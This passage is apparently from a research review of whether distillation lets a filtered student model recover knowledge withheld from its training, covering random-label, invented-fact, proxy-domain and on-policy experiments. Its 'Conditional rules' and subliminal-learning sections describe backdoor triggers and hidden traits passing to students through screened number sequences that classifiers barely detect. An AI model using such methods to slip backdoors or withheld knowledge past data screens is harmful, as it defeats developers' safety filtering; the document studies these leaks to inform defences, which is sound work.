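In the ReLU networks, setting just the smallest of the 100 probabilities for each item to zero did serious damage when the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher. Setting the smallest 10 or 50 to zero did more damage. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that top-k truncation might therefore prevent this kind of leakage.

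I doubt that truncation offers such strong protection. The student learned from the zeros to avoid those classes, and a loss that ignored them might preserve more of the transfer. Khanbayov and Kurban's reconstructions also show that the retained tokens can contain enough information to recover the rest.

The experiments that removed a class are the closest to text screening. When the experimenters removed every item of one class from the student's training data, the student still did well on held-out items of that class. This is stronger evidence than Hinton's experiment, which left out the 3s, because random items share no visible features with the remaining classes. When the experimenters instead kept the items but set that class's probability to zero on all items of other classes, accuracy on the class collapsed and accuracy on the rest barely changed.

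Editing the probabilities may work less well in a language model, where tokens' output rows overlap, as Madl's experiment with a withheld name showed. The ReLU networks had 100 classes and 500 hidden units, so their output rows did not have to overlap.

### GPT-2 and ordinary data

In their test closest to a language model, Behrens and Zdeborová used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They replaced its usual output with a classifier that chose among 1,000 classes. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences, each made of three random numbers and assigned a random class. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

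| Share of the 6,000 sequences shown | Accuracy on the remaining sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Random guessing would have scored 0.1%. The June 2025 version of the paper leaves the teacher's accuracy blank, so these figures may understate the share of the teacher's knowledge that passed to the students. No student fully recovered the teacher's knowledge.

The sequences contained 18,000 numbers drawn from a range of 1,000, so each number appeared in about 18 sequences, and every held-out sequence shared numbers with dozens of others. The teacher's probabilities on those other sequences may have revealed something about the missing class. A gate code that appears in only one context would not leak in this way.

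The teacher and students also started from pretrained GPT-2 models with the same architecture. A filtered student would have its own pretraining and often a different architecture. In the ReLU experiments, Behrens and Zdeborová varied the student's hidden layer from 100 to 2,000 units while keeping the teacher's at 500. Held-out memories still leaked, and narrower students often picked up more, so a small student isn't necessarily safe. But every student was the same type of network as its teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that preferences can pass between models with different architectures and starting weights, though a preference is much simpler than 6,000 random associations.

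The main limitation is that these models were classifiers, which give their whole answer at one position. A language model spreads a fact over several tokens, and its text may never reach the position where the important token would appear. Behrens and Zdeborová acknowledge that their data were synthetic, that most of their models were simple, and that deeper networks might have different thresholds.

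The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, specifies that perfect recovery in logistic classification and networks with one hidden layer occurs when the student matches the teacher on all possible inputs. Counting equations doesn't rule out perfect recovery for a large model. After about 2 million positions, a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096 has supplied as many independent numbers as it has parameters, and distillation can easily use more text than that. But the equations are no longer linear, and a student much smaller than its teacher couldn't reproduce the whole function, so partial leakage seems the more realistic concern.

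Hidden-state distillation may also leak memorized information. In *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, Behrens (2025) trained students on the similarities between the teacher's internal representations of different items, instead of on its logits. These students also did better than chance on items that the teacher had memorized but they had never seen.

Data with real patterns can give the opposite result. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, studied teachers that had trained on test data for ordinary classification tasks. Distillation mostly removed the unfair advantage this gave, although more of it survived when the training and test data were less alike. A student can often match its teacher on ordinary data by learning the general pattern, but random labels have no pattern, so the student can only learn what the teacher memorized. The random-label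 experiments therefore show that memorized information can leak, but they probably exaggerate how much would leak in practice.

### Invented facts

Invented facts in ordinary prose come closer to what a language model would learn. One widely used set, from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), has biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. A program chose each person's birth date, university, major and other details independently at random, except for the city where they worked, which depended on their employer. A leakage test should leave out the city, because a student could infer it from the employer without help from the teacher. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version in which no fact follows from any other, so a model has to recall the answer rather than infer it.

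Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wanted the text in *FictionalQA* to look more like text from the web. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent 100 events, outline the people and places involved in each, and turn the outlines into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. To check that questions about the events weren't guessable, they asked GPT-4o to answer them without the documents. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions it got wrong.

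They describe several alternative datasets. TOFU, made for studying unlearning, contains questions and answers but not the documents behind them. *Fictional Knowledge* tends to cover futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel, and *New News* has only 75 articles.

Even careful invention didn't isolate the facts completely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents covering two-thirds of their invented events and tested them on all of the events. Scores rose almost as much on questions about events the models had never read about as on questions about the others. Training on real web text alone had no such effect. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like, and the events may have overlapped more than intended.

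An ordinary clean teacher is therefore not a strict enough control for a leakage test. If only the main teacher was trained on GPT-4o's fiction, its student might score higher just by learning GPT-4o's style. A better control would be a teacher trained on different events invented by GPT-4o.

Invented facts also tend to suit distillation better than real ones, because an experimenter can repeat them until the teacher is almost certain of each, while teachers are often unsure of real facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that, for the facts the teacher was least certain of, distillation gave about half as strong a training signal for the correct answer as ordinary text did. The gradient formula predicts this for a teacher that gives the right token a probability of about 0.5.

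Unlike random codes, real hazardous facts are connected to ordinary science. A student that knows chemistry might use one leaked detail to work out several others, and a test with random codes cannot show this. Invented facts are also a poor test of skills such as planning or troubleshooting.

### Proxy domains

A proxy domain is a harmless subject, such as medicine, that stands in for hazardous knowledge. The experimenter withholds it and measures how much of it the student learns. A proxy domain is broader than a set of invented facts. It has real documents, textbooks and exams, and its boundaries are often as vague as those of hazardous biology.

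In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine to study how hard it is to teach a model a subject that its pretraining left out. They chose medicine because it depends heavily on knowledge and small models can make measurable progress in it. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the model was supposed to keep.

In a model with about 1 billion parameters, they found that removing medical documents raised the loss on medical exam answers by 1.27 and on biology answers by 0.44. A higher loss means the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. This approach is realistic in that a hazard filter could cause similar damage to neighbouring subjects, which an experiment with imaginary gate codes wouldn't detect. Its main weakness is that the subjects overlap, so the student can learn some medicine from the biology it keeps.

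Loss on text from a whole subject is also a weak measure of factual knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered model on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, until it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. This took only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to contain most of the medicine the unfiltered model had learned, so much of the gain probably came from vocabulary and style. If an experimenter used PubMed loss to measure leakage, a student that had learned only the vocabulary and style of medical papers could appear to have recovered the whole field.

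Researchers testing ways to clean a teacher have used Korean and arithmetic as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, but these have other weaknesses. Korean is easy to recognise, so a classifier would probably screen it out more successfully than hazardous science. Arithmetic follows rules that a student may discover without the teacher, as the modular-addition students did. Both are closer to skills than to collections of facts, so success or failure at withholding them is only indirect evidence about whether a dangerous recipe can be withheld.

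Experiments can also use real events that happened after the student's pretraining. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses 809 questions about things that became public in 2026. The student could not have read about them in pretraining, yet it answered 11.25% of the questions correctly before distillation. Real questions, even about recent events, are easier to guess than random codes.

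### Using invented facts to compare distillation methods

The biography and fictional-event datasets were mostly built to study memorization and unlearning, not distillation. Tang and Yang come closer to testing leakage. They invented 25 lookup tables, each giving a random digit for every pair of digits. Their student learned 20 of the tables, and their teacher learned all 25. As a control, they also distilled from a frozen copy of the student, which had not learned the five extra tables.

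The experiments varied whether the text came from teacher demonstrations or from the student, and whether the loss was forward or reverse KL. With teacher demonstrations and forward KL, a form of logit distillation, Qwen3-4B answered 54.05% of single-step questions about the new tables and Gemma-2-2B answered 93%. Across four models, students of the control teacher averaged 0.03% in the standard on-policy setup.

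Scoring whole answers understates leakage. Each question requires four separate lookups, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If errors are independent, a student that gets 54% of answers right recalls about 86% of individual entries correctly, and one that gets 11% right still recalls about 58%, compared with 10% by chance. A developer trying to withhold a list of facts should care about each entry, so leakage tests should also report accuracy per entry.

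Two features limit what this experiment shows about text screening. First, each table has only 100 entries, and the distillation problems used the same five tables as the test, so they probably covered most of the tested entries. The experiment therefore measures how well a student learns facts that come up in distillation, not whether it can learn facts that a screen has removed. Second, none of the four combinations is ordinary distillation on sampled text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compares training on logits with training on sampled text, using a random network's outputs as the hidden knowledge. The student trained on logits learned part of the network's function, while the student trained on sampled tokens learned only the answer format.

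## Experiments comparing sampled text with logits

Only a few experiments have compared students trained on sampled text with students trained on logits from the same teacher, and their results differ. In a recitation test, sampled text passed on more of what only the teacher had memorized. In a test with a hidden rule for refusing requests, logits passed on far more. The two methods performed about equally on exam questions. Much of the difference in results comes from whether the sampled text contained the knowledge being tested.

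### Reciting web pages

Borkar and colleagues compared the two methods using their 12-billion-parameter teacher and 1.4-billion-parameter student. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a web passage and had it generate the next 50, always using the most likely token. They counted the passage as memorized only if all 50 generated tokens matched the original.

The researchers trained the logit student to match the teacher's probabilities on the original passages at a temperature of 2. To make text for the other student, they gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated the next 206, again choosing the most likely token each time.

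| Model | Share of the million passages it could recite |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% |
| Control: student-sized model fine-tuned on the original passages | 0.17% |
| Student trained on logits | 0.07% |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.07% |

The two students recited equally often, and at least 90% of what each recited was text that both the teacher and the control could recite. But the text student recited 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the control had not, while the logit student recited 18 such passages.

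This gap is weak evidence about text screening, because the researchers used the same 50-token openings to generate the text and to test the students. Whenever the teacher could reproduce a passage, that passage appeared word for word in the text student's training data, where a classifier could have checked it. The logit student was also trained on the passages, along with the teacher's probabilities, so neither student had to learn a passage from some other text.

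Temperature may also have held the logit student back. If a teacher gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. The first token is still the more likely one, but a student that copies the probabilities imperfectly is more likely to rank the second above it, and reciting a passage requires ranking the right token first 50 times in a row. Borkar and colleagues found that students recited less as the temperature rose. Behrens and Zdeborová mostly found the reverse with random labels, because their students relied on the small probabilities that a high temperature magnifies. A developer who raises the temperature and sees less recitation therefore can't assume that less information is leaking.

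The figure of 18 passages is also specific to one pair of models. With Qwen 3 models, the logit student recited 0.26% of the million passages, and only the teacher had otherwise memorized 27% of those. That is about 700 of the roughly 34,500 passages the teacher could recite. Borkar and colleagues compared logits with sampled text only for the Pythia models, so it's unclear whether sampled text would have passed on more in the Qwen family too.

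### Why the students recited so little

Borkar and colleagues explain the logit student's low score using entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is about each next token. They looked at 696 passages that the teacher and the control could recite and the logit student could not. The teacher's entropy on these passages was low. The control's was much higher, yet it still gave the correct tokens high probabilities, which the researchers call forced memorization. Ordinary training gives the correct token all of the target probability, which pushes a small model to reproduce passages it can't predict well. A student trained on logits can learn a flatter distribution when it can't match the teacher's.

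One-hot targets alone can't explain why the control recited so much more than either student, because the text student also trained on one-hot targets. Its text included all 1,372 passages that both the teacher and the control could recite, but it recited only 673 of them, almost the same as the logit student's 676.

In a further test, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the logit student had recited, then distilled the same teacher into a new student on the remaining text. The new student recited only four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher had still memorized nearly all of the 706, but training on its probabilities for other passages did not lead the student to recite them. This is the study's closest test of text screening with logits, and the result is encouraging for long strings. It fits the theoretical point that a long continuation leaks only where the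 retained text leads up to each part of it.

The researchers had to train a first student to find out which passages to remove. They separately built a classifier that could predict these passages in advance from how far each text could be compressed and how predictable it was to the teacher. In a test with three ordinary passages for every memorized one, the classifier caught all the memorized ones, and 99.4% of its flags were correct. In the full dataset, only 706 in a million passages would be memorized, so the same error rate on ordinary passages would produce about 2,000 false alarms per million, few enough for a developer to accept. But the classifier detects repetitive, predictable text, whatever its subject, so it could miss a sentence that reveals a dangerous detail but is neither repetitive nor predictable.

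The classifier would also need refitting for each model family, because Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models memorized completely different passages from the same training set.

Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found that which of the two methods ranked higher depended on the student's size. The teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions and answers. It could reproduce 65.4% of a sample of 3,000 answers.

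| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher's text | Logits | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters | 52.3% | 31.5% | 47.2% | 9.0% |
| 340 million | 43.3% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Singh's largest student had half as many parameters as its teacher, while Borkar's had about an eighth as many. A larger student can copy a confident distribution more closely, which would help it recite. Singh also describes mixing the logit loss with ordinary training on the original answers, which would have increased recitation for reasons unrelated to the teacher. With one dataset and models from 2019, the results are too limited to establish which method passes on more, but they show that a small student's low recitation rate doesn't reliably predict a larger student's rate.

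### Exam questions

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of student identical text that was unrelated to the knowledge they tested. They fine-tuned teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 sequences of numbers and 3,000 answers to general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. One student trained on this text, and another trained on the teacher's top 1,000 logits at every position of the same text, at a temperature of 1.

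The experiments used exam questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The scores below are averages over four student models.

| What the student trained on | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 26.25% | 72.74% |
| Number sequences, as text | 29.42% | 75.09% |
| Number sequences, with logits | 28.15% | 74.66% |
| Dolly answers, as text | 31.06% | 75.90% |
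| Dolly answers, with logits | 31.06% | 75.24% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four routes. If so, text screening would have a serious weakness, because GPQA covers some of the same sciences as a hazard filter, and a classifier would find nothing to flag in a list of numbers.

The GPQA evidence is too weak to support that claim. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and the average gains amount to four to ten questions. Guessing would score 25%, and the students started between 24% and 29%. At that level, scores have a standard error of about three percentage points.

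The scores did rise in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and training method, a more consistent result than noise alone would usually produce. However, some of the rise came from distillation in general. Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment on their smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, using a clean teacher that had not trained on the exam questions. With number sequences, the clean teacher's student also improved, and the exam-trained teacher's student beat it by only three questions when trained on text and two when trained on logits. With Dolly answers, the margins were ten questions for text and eight for logits. Each score came from a single training run.

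The teachers had trained on 448 questions, including all 198 test questions. This overlap is useful in a leakage test, because the teacher is supposed to have memorized the answers. But the teachers got only 57% and 65% of the test questions right, even though Mansurov and colleagues picked the version of each teacher that scored best on this test. The teachers had also practised answering science questions with a single letter. A student could have gained a few points by copying that habit without learning any answers, although it could not have memorized the correct letter for each question, because the options were shuffled between training and testing.

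The ARC results are more reliable because the test is about six times as long. Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher with the exam-trained teacher than with the clean one. Part of that gap exists because the clean teacher slightly lowered the student's score in three of four cases. The exam-trained teacher had trained on a separate set of questions and never saw the test, so its student must have learned something more general than memorized answers, such as a better way of choosing between options.

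The Gemma students barely improved on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger one had little room to improve because it started at 89%. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher scored slightly lower after training on the questions than before, so it had no measurable gain to pass on.

These results suggest that sampled text and logits pass on some exam skill at similar rates, at least within the Qwen family. They do not establish that a student learned scientific facts from lists of numbers.

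### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

The number sequences come from research on subliminal learning. In the owl experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature*, the student and teacher started from the same base model and differed only in that the teacher was instructed to love owls. *Beyond Owls* reports that the preference passed to the student when the two models shared a base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

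van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three smaller models, always using the same model as teacher and student. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It could be very large. After training on number sequences from a Qwen teacher with an instruction to favour Donald Trump, students named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for controls. But it could also go the wrong way, and students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did.

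A simple classifier was trained to tell the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher from those of an ordinary one. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a text screen would have very little signal to detect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation for both the effect and its limits in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's hidden states, and treated that shift as a steering vector. When the student was trained on the teacher's number sequences, its hidden states moved in nearly the same direction.

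To check that this direction mattered, they removed it from the teacher's hidden states while the teacher wrote the numbers, still under its instruction. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference. In a separate test, resetting the same component in a trained student to its original value removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This happens because the same direction makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can fit the altered numbers by moving in that direction, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the change that best fits the numbers is probably unrelated to cats. Consistent with this, steering Qwen towards a trait made it better at predicting number sequences from a Qwen teacher with that trait, while steering a different model, OLMo, towards the same trait made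 it worse at predicting them.

Filtered students usually have their own pretraining, so they don't share a base with an unfiltered teacher. This difference helps protect them from unwanted transfer, but the protection may be incomplete, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports some transfer of preferences between models with different starting weights.

It also makes the GPQA gains from number sequences harder to explain. Qwen3-0.6B has different weights from its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. Mansurov and colleagues also updated all of their students' weights, whereas Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added weights. Either some other mechanism was involved or the small gains were partly due to chance.

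### An unfamiliar function and a familiar skill

A preference for cats requires no new knowledge. *Beyond Owls* also tested whether a student could acquire an ability it lacked, using a small neural network with 420 random weights. The network takes four whole numbers and returns four others. Nobody had published anything about it, so a language model could not have learned its outputs beforehand.

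The experimenters fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The experimenters removed every prompt and response that contained a digit or a word from the task. One student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, trained on the remaining text. Another trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position in that text.

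Each model's score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the model's predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

| Source of the predictions | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best straight-line fit to the teacher's 50,000 examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on sampled text | 0.00 |

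The text student had learned the answer format. All its answers consisted of four numbers, while the base model's did so only 0.1% of the time. But it had learned nothing measurable about which numbers to give.

The result for the other student is more striking because the experimenters had also screened the probabilities it trained on. They masked any digit, number word or word from the task among the teacher's top 32 tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The student therefore learned about a numerical function from the relative probabilities of ordinary words.

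This conflicts with Behrens and Zdeborová's result, where deleting one class from the teacher's probabilities made the student's accuracy on that class collapse. The shared base model probably explains much of the difference. Learning the function changed the teacher's weights, which slightly changed its probabilities for unrelated words. A student that starts from the same base model can match those probabilities by changing its weights in a similar way, and so learn some of the function. A student that starts from different weights might match them without learning the function.

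The experimenters ran the test with three random networks, and the best student scored 0.38. The other two scored 0.21 and 0.25, just below the straight-line fits for their networks. Those fits used 50,000 correct examples and the students had none, so the lower scores still show that information leaked, but they don't show that the students learned the more complicated parts of the function.

When the experimenters added 0.5 to every input, giving values that the teacher had never trained on, the best student's score fell only to 0.29. A steering vector optimized directly on the task had matched the student on ordinary inputs, but its score dropped to 0.11 on the shifted ones. This suggests that the student had learned part of the function itself, and more than a steering vector could represent.

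Sampled text transferred a skill much better when the student already had it in a weak form. The base model correctly counted how often a letter appeared in a list of words 27.3% of the time. The experimenters trained a teacher to do this with 95.2% accuracy, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers reached 59.8% accuracy.

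Several controls support the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, which updated weights throughout the model, the student reached 44.1%, while a student trained on the base model's own answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%. No instruction the experimenters tried raised the base model above 29.8%. They also trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with a different base, on the Qwen teacher's text, which was unrelated to letter counting. Nemotron scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it could learn the skill: direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

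The experimenters did not run the letter-counting test with logits, so its result can't show which method passes on more of an existing skill. It shows that a text screen can miss a large improvement when teacher and student share a base model. This result and the random-network result were strongest in setups that trained only the model's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different positions in the text. *Beyond Owls* acknowledges that training only these layers isn't standard practice.

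### Conditional rules

Mansurov and colleagues found their largest difference between the two methods with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. They trained teachers to refuse prompts that contained the trigger and answer all others normally. The triggers they tried were the invented word "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts with a trigger.

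Students then trained on the same kinds of number sequences and Dolly answers as before. Averaged over all triggers, student models and types of text, students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of prompts with a trigger, slightly below the 2.19% for models with no distillation. Students trained on logits refused 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for the larger Gemma student trained on Dolly logits with the common-word trigger.

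That peak depended on a favourable choice of trigger. Mansurov and colleagues picked the three common words because they occurred often in the distillation text, which gave the student many examples of how each word affected the teacher's probabilities. Students trained on Dolly logits refused on average 57.5% of prompts with the common-word trigger, but only about 22% of those with one of the other three triggers.

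Sampling noise could plausibly explain the gap between text and logits. Suppose the word "name" makes the teacher start a refusal one time in a thousand instead of almost never. If the word appeared in all 3,000 prompts, the sampled answers would contain about three refusals, while the logits would include the raised probability for every prompt. The average training signal is the same in both cases, but three examples are easily lost among thousands of others.

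The students may have learned something broader than the rule. They never reproduced the teacher's fixed refusal sentence. In 14 of 60 refusals, the larger Qwen student trained on logits said that the trigger was a mistake in the prompt, for instance because "BadMagic" isn't a valid database command. It may have learned to refuse whenever a word looked out of place. Mansurov and colleagues do not report testing it with a different odd word, which would have distinguished the two possibilities.

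*Beyond Owls* describes a stricter rule, under which the teacher answered in French if the prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then generated number sequences, and three students trained on its probabilities for about 90,000 of them. On average, the students answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. They never answered in French when the name was male or there was no name. The experimenters had limited the probabilities to tokens that can appear in a number sequence, so no French word or name could reach the students directly.

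The rule also passed through sampled text, but much more slowly. The student trained on text saw 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as the student trained on probabilities, and first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This supports the idea that sampled text can carry the same signal with more noise. The comparison isn't exact, because the experimenters used a different kind of teacher for the text student and trained a different set of added weights. Transfer also depended on which added weights were trained. When the experimenters trained added weights of the usual size throughout the model instead of only in its attention layers, students trained on the teacher's probabilities answered in French no more than 1% of the time.

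Mansurov's 1.72% may somewhat reassure developers, but it comes from a distillation run of only 3,000 examples, and real pipelines often use far more text. The French experiment suggests that when a rule is too weak in the text for a student model to learn from a few thousand samples, the student may still learn it from a few million.

Like the conditional behaviors in these experiments, the hazardous knowledge of a teacher that refuses dangerous requests rarely shows in ordinary text. But the students in these experiments could already refuse requests and write French, so they only had to learn when to do so. A filtered student would need to learn much more than that.

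### The missing test with a filtered student

No published experiment appears to have trained students on filtered data using both sampled text and logits, then tested them for hazardous or invented facts. Tang and Yang used invented lookup tables, but none of their students trained on sampled text alone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes students that started from random weights rather than their teachers' weights. However, the teachers had already been trained to suppress the skill being studied, and the distillation text included examples of it.

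The test with invented gate codes would fill this gap if the experimenters took a student with its own pretraining and trained one copy on the screened text and another on the teacher's probabilities over the same text.

The outcome is hard to predict from the existing comparisons. In most of the clear cases of transfer, the student either trained on text that contained the knowledge or started from the same base model as the teacher. A filtered student trained on screened text would have neither advantage, so these results may exaggerate how much it would learn from unrelated text. On the other hand, number sequences and word lists are far from the withheld subject, while real distillation text would include harmless sentences on neighbouring topics, like the one about the Orvane process, where the teacher can give a high probability to a withheld word.

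| Kind of knowledge | Passed by sampled text | Passed by logits | Main limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim strings | 50 passages that only the teacher had otherwise memorized (Borkar and colleagues); 12.9–31.5% of answers recited (Singh) | 18 passages; 10.0–47.2% of answers | The strings were in the training text |
| Existing skills | Letter counting up from 27.3% to 59.8% (*Beyond Owls*); Qwen3-0.6B up from 50.0% to 57.3% on ARC with Dolly answers (Mansurov and colleagues) | Letter counting not tested; ARC up to 56.7% | Shared base model for letter counting; single runs for ARC |
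| Conditional rules | Refusal on 1.72% of triggered prompts, below the 2.19% without distillation (Mansurov and colleagues); French on 17.0% at best, from 4.5 million sequences (*Beyond Owls*) | Refusal on 20.47%; French on 23.5%, from 90,000 sequences | Students could already refuse and write French |
| New functions | $R^2$ of 0.00 on a random network (*Beyond Owls*) | $R^2$ of 0.38, the best of three networks | Shared base model |

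## Experiments where the teacher grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and several other large developers now use, the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it. A hazard classifier can read the prompts and the student's text, but not the grades. A student trained on filtered data is unlikely to write much hazardous text because it lacks the knowledge, so any hazardous knowledge it gains from the teacher must come through the grades.

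### One training step

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* describes a pipeline that includes a screen. Each step starts with 32 prompts, each the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document.

1. The student continues every prompt, drawing up to 128 tokens at a temperature of 1.
2. A screen drops any continuation that mentions the withheld subject.
3. The teacher and the student each read the remaining text once and compute their next-token distributions at every position the student wrote.
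4. The training program measures the gap between the two distributions at each position and averages the results.
5. It adjusts the student's weights to shrink that gap, and leaves the teacher's weights alone.

The updated student writes the text for the next training step, so the text changes as the student learns. A developer can't screen it in advance like a fixed dataset, so the classifier has to run on each new batch during training.

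### Scoring one token or the whole distribution

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use in the fourth step. The method that needs the least compute, which Thinking Machines uses, scores only the token the student wrote. The score is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. A positive score raises the token's logit and a negative one lowers it. The alternative compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The two methods give the same gradient on average, but they offer different opportunities for screening.

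In the "quenite" example, the teacher gives the fictional mineral a probability of 0.2 and the filtered student gives it one in a million. With sampled-token scoring, training can directly reward "quenite" only after the student writes it. That happens about once in a million tries, and because the word then appears in the text, a classifier can remove it along with its score. With the full distribution, training slightly raises the probability of "quenite" every time the student reaches that position, whatever it writes there.

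If the developer compares only the top $k$ tokens, the result depends on which model's ranking they come from. "Quenite" ranks second for the teacher, so the teacher's top $k$ would include it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the student's top $k$ and rescales both models' probabilities over those tokens. Training then doesn't directly change the probability of a word that is very unlikely under the student.

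### Why reverse KL is slow to add a word

Most on-policy pipelines minimise the reverse KL divergence. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, it is

$$R=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The same softmax derivative as in the forward-KL derivation gives the gradient for the student's logit $s_v$:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_v}=\sum_i p(i)\big(\mathbf{1}[i=v]-p(v)\big)\Big(\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}+1\Big)=p(v)\Big[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}-R\Big]$$

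The 1 inside the last bracket of the sum drops out because the student's probabilities sum to one. Training moves the logit against the gradient.

The factor $p(v)$ in front makes the push on a token roughly proportional to the probability the student already gives it. The forward-KL gradient, $p(v)-q(v)$, has no such factor. For "quenite", the log ratio is −12.2, and $R$ is about 0.6 if the two models divide the probability of the unlisted words in the same way. The upward push is then between 0.000012 and 0.000013, compared with 0.2 under forward KL.

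If each update changed the logit by exactly the size of the push, forward KL would bring "quenite" to a probability of 10% in roughly 60 updates. Reverse KL would take more than 80,000, nearly all of them while the word's probability was still extremely low. But if the student already gave "quenite" a probability of 5%, the reverse-KL push would be about 0.09, not far below the 0.15 from forward KL. Reverse KL should therefore be slow to teach the student a new fact but fairly quick to strengthen one it has partly learned.

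Reverse KL should also be good at removing knowledge. If the student gave "quenite" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it one in a million, reverse KL would push the word down by about 1.9, nearly ten times as much as forward KL.

This argument treats each logit as if training could adjust it separately. In a real model, tokens and contexts share weights, and common optimisers rescale small gradients, so the difference between the two divergences could be much smaller. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much closer a student came to its teacher at fixed positions in mathematical text. When the teacher's preferred tokens lay mostly outside the student's top 8, 16 or 32, a given amount of disagreement predicted about half as much learning as when they lay inside. Half is still much more than the formula would suggest for "quenite", but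 a token outside the top 32 can be thousands of times more likely than a token with a probability of one in a million.

### Tests with facts the student lacked

Tang and Yang's invented lookup tables provide a direct test because the teacher had learned five that were new to the students. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, four student models correctly answered an average of 13.12% of single-step questions about the new tables. Forward KL on the student's own text did far better, raising the score from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. With forward KL, scores were almost the same whether the teacher or the student had written the text.

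Tang and Yang also trained a separate teacher in the skill of combining known lookups in a branching order instead of a simple chain. They compared several objectives on Qwen3-4B, always using the student's own text.

| Objective | Correct on new facts | Correct on unseen branching problems |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
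| Jensen–Shannon divergence (compares each model with their average) | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| ToDi (mixes forward and reverse KL separately for each token) | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| EOPD (adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain) | 13.7% | 78.7% |

Reverse KL passed on the skill as well as forward KL did, so a developer who wanted the skill without the facts would have lost none of the skill by choosing reverse KL. The mixed objectives are harder to predict. ToDi passed on more facts than forward KL alone, while the other two were close to reverse KL. EOPD's score may not be as low for every kind of fact. A teacher that has memorized a table gives almost all its probability to a single choice for each digit, so EOPD would rarely apply forward KL there. It would apply it more often after "The Orvane process uses", where the teacher divides its probability among several words.

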